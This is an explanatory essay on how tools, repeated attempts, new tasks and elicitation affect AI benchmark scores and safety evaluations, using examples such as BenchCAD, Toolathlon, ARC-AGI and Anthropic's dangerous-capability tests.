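To test the second claim, a comparison should change only the model. On AgentVista, Gemini-3-Pro beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 10 tasks without tools, 6 with image tools, 27 with search and 20 with all tools. A lead in all four conditions is better evidence than a lead in one, though its size depends heavily on the tools. On BenchCAD, which of Fable 5 and Opus 5 scores higher depends on the tools, so "more capable" needs a qualification such as "at reconstructing parts when it can run code".

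A test that gives every model the same tools can still be unfair, because a model may have been trained with a different tool format. Its low score could then reflect unfamiliar instructions, as it did for Qwen2.5-VL before RL. Testing each model with a few different tool descriptions would show whether this is the case.

The third claim, about learning from experience, requires a comparison with a tool-only baseline. XSkill's gain over an agent with the same tools and no stored knowledge supports such a claim. Its larger gain over the no-tool score doesn't, because that comparison also adds tools. Comparing Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 doesn't support the claim either, since the two differ in their training data and probably in much else.

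#### What repeated attempts add

Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, can help show whether a tool gives a system new abilities or makes it more reliable. Suppose a model without tools averages 40% on 100 charts. It might always read the same 40 charts correctly and never the other 60, in which case its Pass@5 is also 40%. Or it might have a 40% chance of reading each chart correctly on every attempt, in which case its Pass@5 is about 92%.

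Now suppose tools raise the average to 86% in both cases. In the first case, the tools let the system read at least 46 charts that the model never reads correctly alone. In the second, the model could already read nearly all of them some of the time, and the tools mainly make its answers consistent. Anthropic ran Chartography five times per condition, so Pass@5 for each condition would help distinguish the two cases. Cui and colleagues applied the same reasoning to training when they compared Tool-to-Self with its original model over 256 attempts.

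Repeated attempts can also reverse a ranking. Toolathlon has 108 office and web tasks, and Anthropic gave each model three attempts at every task.

| Model | Average score | Solved at least once | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 77.8 | 81.5 | 73.1 |
| Sonnet 5 | 74.7 | 84.3 | 65.7 |

Sonnet 5 solved three more tasks than Fable 5.1 at least once, but the number it solved on every attempt was eight lower. A user who can check the answers and try again might do slightly better with Sonnet, while Fable is the better choice for one who needs the first answer to be right. The three-task difference is small and may partly come from Fable's safety filters, which stopped four of its attempts. Anthropic counted those as failures and ran Sonnet without the filters.

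#### What new tasks add

A score on familiar tasks can also overstate how well a model handles unfamiliar ones. BenchCAD came out in May 2026, and Fable 5.1's training data extends to June 2026, so the model may have seen some of the test material. If it did, its programs would be no less correct, but they would be weaker evidence of how well it reconstructs unfamiliar parts.

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are designed to reduce this problem. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the model must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the benchmarks, verifies scores on sets of puzzles that are only partly accessible to outsiders. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 achieved verified scores of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

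Restricting access to the puzzles makes it harder to train on the answers, but software built around a model can still contribute to its score. A developer could add a program that has the model propose a rule, checks the rule against the example grids and asks for another if the rule fails. Such a program might raise the score on new puzzles without any change to the model. A verified score therefore supports a claim about the model only if the entry also shows whether the model had this kind of help.

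### Elicitation and safety tests

Elicitation means drawing out an ability a model already has, for example with a better prompt. Whether giving a model a tool counts as elicitation depends partly on how the term is defined. On BenchCAD, Fable 5.1 has the same weights with and without the container, and it can write the reconstruction program either way. The container lets it run the program and notice mistakes. One could say that the container brings out the model's ability to design parts, or that the model and the container together have an ability that neither has alone.

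Search is a clearer case of a tool supplying knowledge that the model lacks. If a model doesn't know a beer's alcohol content, it can find it with a search engine, relying on its weights only for the ability to search and read.

For a safety evaluator, this distinction often matters less than the full system's score, because the evaluator wants to know what someone could do with the model, and that person can usually give it a search engine and somewhere to run code. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological risk is whether the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The person would still have received that help if the model needed a web search to provide it.

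An evaluator who tests only the bare model can therefore badly underestimate the risk. On Chartography, Fable 5.1 scores 42.6% on its own and 86.2% with a cheap container. Underestimating a model's ability to read charts is harmless, but a similar error about a dangerous ability could lead a company to release a model with too few safeguards.

Anthropic runs some tests on Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards, to measure underlying capability, and others on Fable 5.1 to measure what an ordinary user would encounter. It also tests a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. The model has code tools and in some cases web search in the laboratory-protocol tests, but no tools in the protein-design tests. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, also tested Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic says METR's findings agree with its own assessment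 that the risk from automated AI research is low.

When a model succeeds with some set of tools, that system can do the task, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because a user might still succeed with a better prompt, another tool or more attempts. It helps to read the failed attempts and check whether the model lacked the ability or ran into faulty software. In the published Toolathlon results, for instance, 11 of Opus 4.8's 324 attempts produced no record of any work and counted as failures. Anthropic attributes most of the roughly three-point difference between those results and its own to such attempts.

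A high score from a fully equipped system can also mislead. Anthropic tested whether the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run a political influence campaign, and the model scored in the range Anthropic associates with a risk threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. Better elicitation wouldn't resolve whether success in the simulation would carry over to real people.

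The source of an ability still matters when a company chooses safeguards. If a dangerous ability depends on a specialized database that the company controls, restricting access to the database may be enough. Removing web search would help much less, because users can search themselves and paste in what they find. If the ability is in the model's weights, the company would have to change the model, filter its answers or limit who can use it.

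### Ranking whole systems or models alone

The best argument for ranking whole systems is that people use them. A tool-free score may be a poor measure of a model that its developer expects to have a container, and some tests cannot be run without tools. OSWorld 2.0, for example, requires an agent to move a mouse and type. Cost and running time also depend on the whole system. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists the model first on its general index, with 65 points, and reports $26.54 and about 44 minutes per task. As the title indicates, those figures apply to one effort setting and include a backup model.

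A ranking of systems can give the wrong impression of the models they use. Gemini-3-Flash solved 21.05% of AgentVista's tasks with one attempt at each. When Su and colleagues had it make 16 attempts and pick the best answer itself, it solved 30.62%, more than the larger Gemini-3-Pro solved with one attempt (27.27%). A leaderboard that labeled the last two scores only "Flash" and "Pro" would suggest that the smaller model was better, although Pro might also improve with 16 attempts.

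Rankings of models alone are useful to developers who will build their own tools around a model and to researchers tracking progress in training. These rankings require every model to run in the same software, which can favor some models over others. A company may have trained its model to call tools in a particular way, and a leaderboard that uses another way will make the model look worse than it is in the company's own product. Letting each company supply its own software removes that disadvantage, but the scores then reflect differences in software as well as in models.

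Publishing three scores for each model would resolve much of this: one without tools, one with a standard set of tools, and one with the developer's preferred system. The first, where it makes sense, shows what the model can do unaided. The second allows a fair comparison of how well models use the same tools. Buyers and safety evaluators would probably care most about the third, along with its cost. On BenchCAD, the first two scores would have been enough to show that Fable 5 and Opus 5 were nearly equal without tools and far apart with them.
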